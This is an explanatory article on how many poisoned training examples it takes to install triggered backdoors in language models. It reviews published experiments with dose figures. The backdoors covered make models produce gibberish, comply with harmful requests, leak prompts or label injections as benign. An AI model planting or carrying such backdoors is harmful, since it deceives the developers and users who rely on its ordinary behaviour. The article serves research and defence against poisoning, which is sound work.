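# How many poisoned examples it takes to install a conditional behaviour in a language model

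## What it means to install a conditional behaviour, and how the dose is counted

A conditional behaviour, or backdoor, is something a language model does only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger may be a rare string of characters, a topic, a date, or a certain input length. Without the trigger, the model can behave like any other, so ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor unless the tests happen to include the trigger.

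Backdoors get into models through training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples. These may be on the public web, where developers collect text for a model's first training, or in the smaller sets of examples that outside contractors often supply for later training. Safety researchers also install conditional behaviours deliberately, in models they call model organisms, to test whether their inspection methods can find a known quirk. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to install one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Other experiments have produced figures from a couple of dozen to many thousands, most of them in different units.

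### From training text to behaviour

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn a text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During pretraining, a program feeds the model batches of text from a huge corpus and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Each adjustment is called a gradient step, and the learning rate scales its size.

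Several of the pretraining experiments on poisoning follow a convention of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues take this ratio from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), whose model Chinchilla gave it the name Chinchilla-optimal. Larger models are therefore trained on more text, with 12 billion tokens for 600 million parameters and 260 billion for 13 billion. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) uses the same term for a ratio of 25, with 15 billion tokens for 0.6 billion parameters and 100 billion for 4 billion.

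Fine-tuning is further training of an already pretrained model on a much smaller set of examples. Post-training is the collective name for the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and it uses three main methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt with a target response and makes that response more probable.
- Preference optimisation gives it two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.
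- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

Many of the smaller experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, it learns two smaller matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and the model then uses W + BA, with BA multiplied by a scaling factor. If d and k are both 4,096 and the rank r is 16, B and A have about 131,000 trainable numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in W. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, points out that people share hundreds of thousands of these adapters on public hubs and often run them after a quick check at most.

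A poisoned example is a training document or conversation that someone planted to teach a model the link between trigger and behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) trains a small model to answer questions about capital cities, and to give the right answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, the experimenters put a short, odd phrase before the question and change the target answer to agree with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model agrees with wrong suggestions when the phrase is present and otherwise corrects them.

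All the other examples are clean examples. Some are unrelated to the behaviour, and others are contrast examples, which pair the same kind of prompt, without the trigger, with the ordinary answer. If two training sets have the same number of poisoned examples, but one adds 1,000 clean examples of unrelated chat and the other adds 1,000 contrast examples, they have the same poison rate but may well produce different models.

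### The two rates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour. In the capital-city case a working backdoor has an ASR near 100%. But a model that had learned to agree with every user, phrase or no phrase, would also reach 100%, and it would have no backdoor at all. A claim of installation therefore needs a second rate, taken on prompts without the trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, define the pair. For a model M and a prompt x, let Y(x) be the set of answers that count as the behaviour. Then

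r = E[1{M(x) ∈ Y(x)}], with x drawn from the triggered prompts, and

r_c = E[1{M(x) ∈ Y(x)}], with x drawn from prompts that lack the trigger feature.

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the answer counts and 0 when it does not, so each expectation is a proportion. The first is the ASR, and the second is the false-trigger rate.

Ideally the two sets of prompts differ only in the trigger. Wang and colleagues' models answer multiple-choice medical questions, and the trigger is a fact about the patient. In one case, the behaviour is to pick the most aggressive treatment when the patient is young. The untriggered set changes the patient's age and keeps the rest of the pipeline the same.

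Four invented models show what the two rates can do.

| Invented model | Rate with the trigger | Rate without the trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1% | 94 points |
| B | 30% | 1% | 29 points |
| C | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
| D | 12% | 10% | 2 points |

Model A is a selective installation because the behaviour is frequent with the trigger and almost absent without it. Model B is a weak installation. The trigger clearly has an effect, but not a reliable one, and the behaviour is exactly as rare on ordinary prompts as in A. Model C is a strong but unselective installation. Reporting the ASR alone would group C with A, and reporting the difference alone would rank C above B, even though C misbehaves on four ordinary prompts in ten.

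D might show a very weak installation or none. With 100 prompts in each condition, a gap of two points is well within sampling error. It would take roughly 2,000 independent prompts per condition for that gap to be two standard errors from zero. D also needs to be compared with a clean model, one trained the same way but without the poison. If the clean model also shows the behaviour on 10% of prompts, the poison did not cause the 10% in D's third column.

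Such baselines can be high. Before any training, Wang and colleagues' model chose the aggressive treatment for 29.6% of the young patients and 22.8% of the others, partly because aggressive treatment is sometimes the right answer. They therefore set the pass mark for that behaviour at 60% or more with the trigger and 30% or less without it. For another behaviour, a particular diagnosis for women, the starting rates were 4.4% and 2.4%, and the pass marks were 75% or more and 5% or less. A false-trigger rate of 25% would pass for the first behaviour but fail for the second. Although they were trying to build conditional models and had full control of the data, only 163 of the 603 checkpoints they trained across three behaviours passed on both rates.

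Many papers report "clean accuracy" instead of a false-trigger rate, and the term has two meanings. Souly and colleagues use it for the share of untriggered outputs that do not show the behaviour, which is 100% minus the false-trigger rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses it for the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, about 88%. The false-trigger rate can't be calculated from that figure, because the other 12% are wrong answers, which may not agree with the user.

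Ordinary prompts are also an easy test of selectivity. A harder test uses near-triggers, which are cues that resemble the real trigger but are wrong. Souly and colleagues define near-trigger accuracy as the share of near-trigger prompts on which the model does not show the behaviour. One of their models, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so it showed the behaviour on 7% of near-trigger prompts.

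Lelle found a far looser trigger, much broader than the one in the training data. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier with a LoRA adapter that labels prompts as benign or as injections, which are attempts to smuggle in instructions. The poison taught it to label injections benign if they cited one particular technical document. After 25 poisoned examples, the exact citation worked every time. Citations of other documents in the same series, which were not in the training data, worked 92% of the time. Citations of other standards bodies worked 20% of the time, and random rare phrases 3%. Without near-trigger tests, this model would look like model A in the table.

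### Units of dose

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data. The poison rate is their share of that data, measured in examples or tokens. If the corpus grows while the count stays fixed, the rate falls, so the same finding can sound like its opposite when stated as a rate instead of a count. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

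Neither the number of examples nor their share of the training set gives a very useful comparison with Lelle's 25 examples, each a prompt with a one-word answer. Lelle's dose is a tenth of the 13-billion-parameter model's by count, but its share of the training set, about 4%, is tens of thousands of times larger.

The dose also depends on how many times each poisoned example is repeated. Lelle trained for 200 gradient steps on 16 examples each, which makes 3,200 presentations from a set of about 570 examples. Each example appeared five or six times, so the 25 poisoned ones account for about 140 presentations. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned with a single pass, where 25 poisoned examples mean 25 presentations. Counting only the distinct poisoned examples would miss this roughly fivefold difference.

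The dose can also be counted in gradient steps. Fifty poisoned examples contribute to one weight update if they share a batch, and to fifty if each is in a separate batch. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples to reach the same ASR when the examples were packed more densely into batches. They hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. The size of the steps also matters. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on the same behaviour with 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% fell from 90 to 20 as they raised the learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16.

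A count of poisoned examples also needs to be reported with the clean examples mixed in. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters learned a conditional behaviour from 5,000 poisoned examples only when clean examples were added to them.

Finally, the measured ASR depends on when the model is tested. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports results for a 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on a corpus that was 0.1% poison. Its ASR was 0.2% directly after pretraining and 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning. These figures are Pass@32, a lenient score that counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts shows the behaviour. The paper also reports Pass@1, the success rate for single attempts, which can be much lower. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, Pass@32 is about 27%.

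The smallest dose in that paper, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, is 500,000 tokens if the share is by tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At that dose, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts at the end of post-training. Souly and colleagues installed a different and much simpler behaviour and measured it before any post-training, so the results do not conflict, but a similar token count does not guarantee a similar effect. Counts are safest to compare within one experiment, where the behaviour, the test and the training settings stay fixed while the dose varies.

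### Reading a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots the ASR against the poison count. Lelle's curve is a useful example because it has two versions. The first used one training run at each of 0, 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50 poisoned examples. The ASR was 1.7% at 10 and 100% at 25, which suggested an abrupt jump. The second used three runs at every count from 15 to 24 and showed a more gradual rise with an uneven stretch.

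| Poisoned examples | Runs | Mean ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% | |
| 15 | 3 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 18 | 3 | 45.6% | 13.9 points |
| 19 | 3 | 56.1% | 5.5 points |
| 21 | 3 | 78.9% | 15.5 points |
| 22 | 3 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 3 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | |

An installation threshold is the poison count above which runs reach a stated ASR, so the threshold on this curve depends on the ASR chosen. Lelle gives three: 15 examples for a detectable effect, 19 for success about half the time, and 23 for success above 90%. The first is imprecise because Lelle tested no counts between 10 and 15, and a detectable effect could begin anywhere in that gap. The figure of 250 documents is imprecise for the same reason. Souly and colleagues tried 100, 250 and 500; 100 failed and 250 worked, so the threshold is above 100 and no higher than 250.

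The dip from 21 to 22 examples is almost certainly noise. The three runs at each count differ by their seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. With three runs and a standard deviation of 21.7 points, the mean at 22 is uncertain by about 12 points. Lelle attributes the spread to which examples happened to receive the trigger, some being more effective than others. That may be right, but the seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, and the experiment can't separate the three effects. A single run in the middle of the slope is weak evidence, because two experimenters could each measure correctly at 22 examples and one find a working backdoor while the other finds a failed one.

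Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to install a switch to gibberish. They tracked the average rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and counted a rise above 50 as a success. Unlike an attack success rate (ASR), this average does not show the share of prompts on which the switch occurred.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) shows how much the attack success rate can depend on what counts as the behaviour. The experimenters poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo so that it would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Beyond about 50 poisoned examples, the triggered model nearly always produced a one-word agreement and then stopped. The attack success rate is close to 100% if the agreement counts as the behaviour, but close to zero if the model has to give the harmful answer.

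The false-trigger rate also varies with the number of poisoned examples, though papers plot this less often. *The 'Sure' Trap* also covers two open Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Their rate of agreement without the trigger varied widely at small poison counts and settled near zero only at 50 to 100 poisoned examples. The false-trigger rate can also change during a single training run. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used reinforcement learning, and the behaviour appeared on up to a third of untriggered requests midway through training and on under 1% at the end.

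The usual formula for the standard error of a measured rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when the rate is close to zero. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) has larger tests than most, with 435 trigger prompts and 1,000 control prompts per model and one answer to each. At an ASR of 50%, the formula gives a reasonable standard error of 2.4 points for the 435 trigger prompts. But if none of the 1,000 control prompts sets off the behaviour, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly.

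When a test finds no false triggers, the rule of three estimates how high the true rate could still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false triggers in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives p ≈ 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 prompts. A model with a false-trigger rate of 0.3% would therefore show no false triggers in about one in twenty tests of that size. Smaller tests leave room for higher rates. Lelle's test set has 60 injection prompts, so finding no false triggers is compatible with a rate of about 5%. Wang and colleagues use 50 prompts per condition, so the same result is compatible with a rate of nearly 6%, which is above their own 5% tolerance for the diagnosis behaviour.

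Whether 0.3% is negligible depends on how rare the trigger is. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a model with a false-trigger rate of 0.3% will show the behaviour about 30 times without the trigger for every time with it. The rule also applies only to prompts like those in the test. *The Model Organism Lottery* used general chat for its control prompts and screened out anything on the trigger's topic, so even a perfect score on them doesn't show how the model responds to prompts close to the trigger.

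## The first measurements, 2023 and 2024: counts, percentages and model size

In 2023 and 2024, researchers made the first measurements of how much poisoned data it takes to install a behaviour in a large language model. They found that about a hundred poisoned examples could install a simple behaviour almost completely during fine-tuning, and they got mixed results on whether larger models are easier to poison. They could not tell whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples mattered, because the two changed together in their experiments.

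### A hundred examples in instruction tuning

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, studied instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model many tasks at once, each introduced by a written instruction. Organisations often collect the examples from users and volunteers, any of whom could add poisoned ones. The paper tested versions of T5 with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. T5 takes one text as input and generates another.

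The training set covered ten classification tasks with about 500 examples each. Half of the tasks were to judge whether a text was favourable, and half whether it was toxic. The trigger was a name, and the poisoned examples trained the models to give any text containing that name the positive label (favourable, or not toxic), however hostile the text was.

Wan and colleagues tried between 20 and 400 poisoned examples, roughly 0.4% to 8% of a training set of about 5,000, and spread them evenly over five of the ten tasks. They then inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen tasks outside the training set and counted how many the models labelled positive, so a high ASR also meant that the behaviour had spread to new tasks. With 100 poisoned examples, the ASR was 92.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model and about as high for the 11-billion one. Accuracy on ordinary test texts did not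 fall.

The ASR rose unevenly with the number of poisoned examples. For instance, the 11-billion-parameter model departed from the trend at 200 examples. When Wan and colleagues repeated the 3-billion-parameter sweep three times, with different poisoned examples and seeds, the average ASR rose almost steadily.

The figure of 100 also depends on the training schedule. The models went through the data ten times, so 100 poisoned examples meant 1,000 presentations. After two passes, or 200 presentations, the ASR of the 3-billion-parameter model was only 21.4%. With all ten passes but one-tenth of the learning rate, the ASR was 29.9%.

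The choice of examples mattered too. Wan and colleagues normally used a scoring method to select poisoned examples. A hundred examples picked at random did better than the selected ones on held-out tasks about favourable and unfavourable texts (83.8% against 69.2%) but much worse on toxicity tasks (37.7% against 70.7%). Most of the experiments used poisoned examples with wrong labels. Correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would find harder to spot, gave an ASR of 55.6% at 100 examples, 71.6% at 200 and 77.6% at 400, so even 400 of them were less effective than 100 mislabelled ones.

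Wan and colleagues concluded that larger models are easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, the attack success rate of the 3-billion-parameter model was more than twice that of the 770-million-parameter one. The rate differed little between the 3-billion and 11-billion models, but it was already close to its maximum at 3 billion, so the test couldn't have shown a large increase. With correctly labelled poisoned examples, the smallest model's rate reached only 24.8%.

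In the second experiment, unlike the first, poisoning harmed the larger model less. The models trained on 756 tasks of many kinds, with poisoned examples meant to ruin their answers to any task whenever the name appeared. Scores on held-out tasks fell by 36.9 points for the 770-million-parameter model and by 25.0 for the largest model, which had 11 billion parameters. Inserting the name lowered an unpoisoned model's scores by 8.1 points, so poisoning accounted for perhaps 17 points of the largest model's loss.

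This experiment also showed that the same number of poisoned examples can install the behaviour strongly or almost not at all. Wan and colleagues held the count at 756 examples and varied the number of tasks that contained them. With the poison in two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than in the unpoisoned model. With 18 tasks, they fell by 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the training run, and with 36 tasks, by 42.9 to 46.0.

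Later fine-tuning experiments produced strong effects with fewer examples. Lelle's classifier, for example, needed 23 to reach an attack success rate above 90%. The finding on model size was less certain from the start.

### Twenty-four models at the same doses

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) objected that Wan and colleagues had tested three sizes from one model family, without error bars, and had found opposite trends in their two experiments. Bowen and Murphy's team fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using LoRA with the frozen weights compressed to save memory. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so each model saw at most 100 poisoned examples, five times each.

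The poison taught one of three behaviours:

- answering harmful requests, with no trigger;
- hostility towards one politician, which they tested only with questions about him;
- writing insecure code when the prompt gives a particular year, and safe code when it gives the year before.

Only the third case has both a trigger and contrast examples, so it is the closest to a conditional behaviour. A judge model scored the responses, and in the third case an automatic check for the security flaw also contributed to the score. Bowen and colleagues analysed how much each model's score changed from its score before fine-tuning. Because the scores are graded, their results can't be read as an attack success rate.

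To test for a size trend, they fitted a regression of the form

score change = αₛ + β log N,

with a further adjustment for each poison rate. N is the number of parameters, and αₛ gives each family s its own baseline, so the slope β comes from comparing larger and smaller models within families. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the behaviour at the same dose. After five passes over the data, the results were:

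| Behaviour | Slope β | p-value | Implied change for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Hostility towards a politician | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Insecure code in a given year | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The last column assumes natural logarithms. Harmful answers are scored from 0 to 1 and the other two behaviours from −1 to 1, so even the significant effects are modest. For the date-triggered code, a slope this far from zero would turn up about one time in eight if model size had no effect. Bowen and colleagues call that evidence suggestive but inconclusive. People often cite their paper for the claim that larger models are easier to backdoor, but the only backdoor they tested was the date-triggered code, for which they did not establish the trend.

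The p-values are also in some doubt. Runs on related models are not independent, so the analysis has to group them. The runs are grouped by model according to the paper's text, but by family according to the caption of its results table. Grouping by family would give only eight groups, and with so few, this method can produce p-values that are too small.

Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, did not follow the trend. Its larger versions learned less than its smaller ones, with estimated slopes of −0.063 for harmful answers and −0.141 for hostility. Bowen and colleagues corrected for having picked out Gemma-2 after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate a difference. After the correction, the probability that the true slope was negative was 96% for harmful answers, over 99.9% for hostility and 64% for the code behaviour. They note that the smallest Gemma-2 was unusually easy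 to poison for its size, so the exception may have more to do with that model's weakness than with the robustness of the larger ones.

Without Gemma-2, the trend for the code behaviour is significant after every pass but the first. This makes a general trend more plausible, but excluding the one family that doesn't fit it also makes the test more likely to find one.

Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned several of OpenAI's models through its public service, and most did not learn the date-triggered behaviour at any dose. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree with 100 poisoned examples. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the same number had almost completely installed a change of label. Writing insecure code only in a certain year is probably harder to learn than giving one label whenever a name appears, though the models and training settings also differed.

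Small and large models saw the same amount of clean data in these experiments. In pretraining, larger models usually see more, which dilutes the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues later cited Bowen and colleagues' result as a reason to expect that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. When they used more training data for larger models, the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same.

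### A sweep that starts on the plateau

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of backdoor methods that includes a small test of how the ASR changes with the number of poisoned examples. The behaviour was complying with harmful requests. With a rare word as the trigger, the ASR was 82.7% at 100 poisoned examples, 86.8% at 200, 87.3% at 300 and 87.9% at 400. With the 120 test prompts specified in the benchmark's set-up, that gain of about five points is only slightly more than one standard error. The ASR rose a little more with two other triggers, from 85.5% to 94.9% for a phrase giving the year and from 81.2% to 89.5% for a phrase naming a topic.

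These results are on a plateau, so they don't show where the installation threshold is. The lowest dose already gave an ASR above 80%, so the steep part of the curve must be below 100 examples. Someone who saw only these four doses might conclude that the number of poisoned examples hardly matters.

The ASR also makes the installation look more successful than it was, because it doesn't count compliance without the trigger. In the benchmark's main results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the same kind of trigger gave an ASR of 87.9%, but the poisoned model also complied with 35.4% of harmful requests without the trigger, compared with 21.1% for the original model. The poison apparently weakened the model's refusals in general as well as linking compliance to the trigger. For the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the ASR was 90.9% and the rate without the trigger was only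 9.1%. The sweep doesn't include rates without the trigger, so it can't show whether more poison made the behaviour more or less selective.

### Percentages of a pretraining corpus

The experiments described so far used at most a few thousand poisoned examples. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned pretraining data instead and stated the dose as a percentage of the corpus. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, ranging from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models into assistants with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, both on clean data. The main dose was 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million poisoned tokens.

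They tested four behaviours and counted one as persistent if it still had a measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. By that fairly low standard, three of the four persisted.

The strongest behaviour was a switch to gibberish. The poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and were indistinguishable from clean models when the trigger was absent. The second behaviour was repeating the text of the prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a known method of extracting prompts from clean models by asking for them in a particular way. The backdoor leaked slightly less than that method in the smallest model and more in the larger ones.

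The third was a bias towards a chosen product or a false fact. It also persisted, but it had no trigger and affected every user who asked about the subject, so it was not a conditional behaviour.

Compliance with harmful requests did not persist through post-training, although another behaviour was almost completely reliable at the same poison rate. The poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give unsafe answers, but the trigger still often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, trained on about 5% of the data in a full run, may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern.

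Zhang and colleagues varied the dose only for the gibberish behaviour.

| Poison rate | Poisoned tokens out of 100 billion | Gibberish after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| 0.01% | 10 million | Similar to 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 1 million | Clearly present |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | No clear effect |

Every model was trained on the same corpus, so each percentage meant the same number of poisoned tokens at every model size, and the amount of clean data was also constant. Only prompt repetition became stronger with model size, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern for the other behaviours. But the smallest model was trained on about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 14, and this difference could have hidden an effect of size.

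### What a fixed percentage assumes

Stating the dose as a percentage works while the corpus stays the same size, but can mislead when the percentage is applied to a larger model. If the required poison rate is ρ and the corpus has D tokens, the attacker needs ρD poisoned tokens. With Chinchilla-optimal training, D grows in proportion to model size, so at a fixed ρ the number of poisoned tokens needed does too.

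The next table shows how many poisoned documents two of Zhang and colleagues' rates would imply if documents averaged 1,680 tokens, as they did in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents at 0.1% | Documents at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 240 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 830 |
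| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 1,500 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 833,000 | 8,300 |

On this assumption, large models would be the safest. An attacker who could poison a 600-million-parameter model with 71 documents would need more than a hundred times as many to poison a 70-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues note that 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens.

"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" justifies its 0.1% dose by noting that attackers could time Wikipedia edits to appear in the copies developers download. It cites an estimate that this could affect at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The estimate supports the idea that attackers could place a lot of text, but not that they could control a fixed percentage of a training corpus. If developers add other web pages to the corpus, the edited articles become a smaller share of it, even though their token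 count stays the same. It is therefore more natural to measure an attacker's budget as an amount of text than as a share of the corpus.

Souly and colleagues later tested the assumption with the same kind of gibberish behaviour. Their 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, 100,000 tokens had no clear effect and a million worked, so the two results agree fairly well in tokens, although Zhang and colleagues tested after post-training and Souly and colleagues before it. The results have different implications for larger models, because at 0.001% a 13-billion-parameter model would need about 1,500 documents, six times as many as Souly and colleagues used.

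### Why the early designs could not separate count from rate

If every training set has 5,000 examples, the poison rate is the poison count divided by 5,000, so a plot of the ASR against the rate differs from a plot against the count only in the labels on the horizontal axis.

Wan and colleagues' result could mean that the model needs 100 poisoned examples, however much clean data surrounds them, or that 2% of the data must be poisoned. In a set of 5,000 examples, both explanations predict success at 100 and failure well below it. In a set of 50,000, the first still predicts success at 100, but the second predicts that the attacker would need 1,000. Wan and colleagues did not test the larger set with the same behaviour.

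Bowen and colleagues had the same problem, because a lower poison rate always meant fewer poisoned examples. They checked whether the size trend weakened at lower rates and got mixed results. After one pass over the data, it was weaker at low rates for two of the three behaviours, but after further passes that difference disappeared for one and reversed for the other. Even a clear result would have been ambiguous, since rate and count changed together. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, a tenfold cut in the percentage was also a tenfold cut in poisoned tokens. Li and colleagues' sweep doesn't separate the two either, because the ASR was high at every dose and no threshold in count or percentage was visible.

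To separate the effects of count and percentage, researchers needed to keep the poisoned examples the same and change the amount of clean data around them. Adding more models would not have done this. Souly and colleagues ran the missing experiment in 2025, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and found that the count mattered far more than the percentage.

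## The 250-document experiment: pretraining models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch on corpora that each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, along with 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of clean text. In corpora of every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. If the percentage of poisoned text had determined the outcome, a number of documents that was barely enough in the small corpora should have been too few in the large ones. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich, and in October 2025 they called it the largest pretraining poisoning experiment to date.

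### The 72 runs

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on a Chinchilla-optimal corpus, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on corpora of half and double that length. Testing three doses of poisoned documents on each of these eight pairings of model and corpus gave 24 configurations, and training each configuration with three seeds gave 72 models. The poisoned documents were spread at random through the corpus, so a model halfway through training had been trained on about half of them.

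| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Training tokens per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% | 24 million |
| 600 million | 12 billion (standard) | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0018% | 96 million |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0021% | 80 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion (standard) | 0.0011% | 160 million |
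| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0005% | 320 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion (standard) | 0.0003% | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion (standard) | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion |

The shares in the table assume an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, or 420,000 tokens for 250 documents. This token figure is less certain than the document count, because the lengths the paper gives for the parts of a poisoned document add up to only about 800 tokens on average. The two averages probably come from different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. One tokenizer may need several tokens for an odd string that another stores as a single token. If 800 is the better figure, every share roughly halves, but the comparison between models doesn't change.

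The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured a backdoor for complying with harmful requests that early, because a model without safety training will usually continue a harmful text with or without the trigger. Such a backdoor only becomes visible after later training has taught the model to refuse.

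### Perplexity and the pass mark

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ].

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model were choosing evenly among 20 candidates at each step. Fluent text has a lower perplexity than random tokens because most of its words are fairly predictable from the words before them.

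The test used 300 excerpts of ordinary text from outside the training data. The model continued each excerpt twice, once with the trigger added at the end and once without. The experimenters calculated the average perplexity of the triggered continuations minus that of the untriggered ones. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because the text was noticeably degraded at about that level.

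A rise of 50 in perplexity is large compared with the starting values. In Anthropic's published charts of the experiment, text generated without the trigger had a perplexity of roughly 25 to 50 for the smallest model and under 30 for the two largest. But the measure is an average, so a rise of 200 could mean that every continuation became somewhat garbled, or that half became very garbled and half stayed fluent.

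All 72 models were trained on some poisoned documents, so the experiment had no clean control to test whether an odd string at the end of a prompt might disrupt a model that had never been trained on it. Something like this happened early in training. The smallest model's triggered perplexity started at about 200 to 350, when it had seen few or no poisoned documents, and then fell to between 50 and 100 as the model improved. The runs with 100 poisoned documents are the closest to a clean comparison. Their triggered perplexity also fell, and then stayed low to the end of training at every model size, so the later rise in the other runs must come from the additional poisoned documents.

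### When the behaviour appeared

With 250 or 500 documents, all the models passed easily, with final rises of more than 200. The figures below are approximate readings from Anthropic's charts of when the behaviour appeared, for 250 documents and the standard corpora.

| Parameters | Training completed when the rise began | Poisoned documents met by then | Rise late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
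| 600 million | 75% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 45% | 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 and 13 billion | 55% to 60% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

With 500 poisoned documents, the effect began to rise in all four model sizes after 20% to 25% of training, when the models had trained on 100 to 125 of those documents, and it finished between 355 and 460. Doubling the number of poisoned documents made the gibberish appear much earlier, but it made the final effect much stronger only in the smallest model.

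These timings help to explain why 100 documents failed. In the longer runs, the behaviour generally began to appear only after a model had trained on more than 100 poisoned documents, and a run with 100 in total ended just before that point. The threshold for the larger models may therefore be closer to 100 than to 250.

The timings can't replace runs with intermediate numbers of poisoned documents, though. In a 500-document run, the model processes its 125th poisoned document a quarter of the way through training. If the corpus contained only 125, the model would process the last one near the end, after training on four times as much clean text. For the larger models, the curves for 250 and 500 documents nearly coincide when plotted against the number of poisoned documents processed, so a twofold difference in spacing mattered little. The curves match less closely at 600 million parameters.

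### How much growth the results allow

The pass-or-fail results put the threshold between 100 and 250 documents at every model size, but it could still more than double from the smallest model to the largest. Thresholds of 110 and 240, for example, would produce the same results.

They do limit how fast the threshold can grow. Suppose that it rises as Dᵇ, where D is the number of training tokens. Between the standard corpora of the smallest and largest models, D grows 21.7-fold while the threshold grows less than 2.5-fold, so

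b < ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.30.

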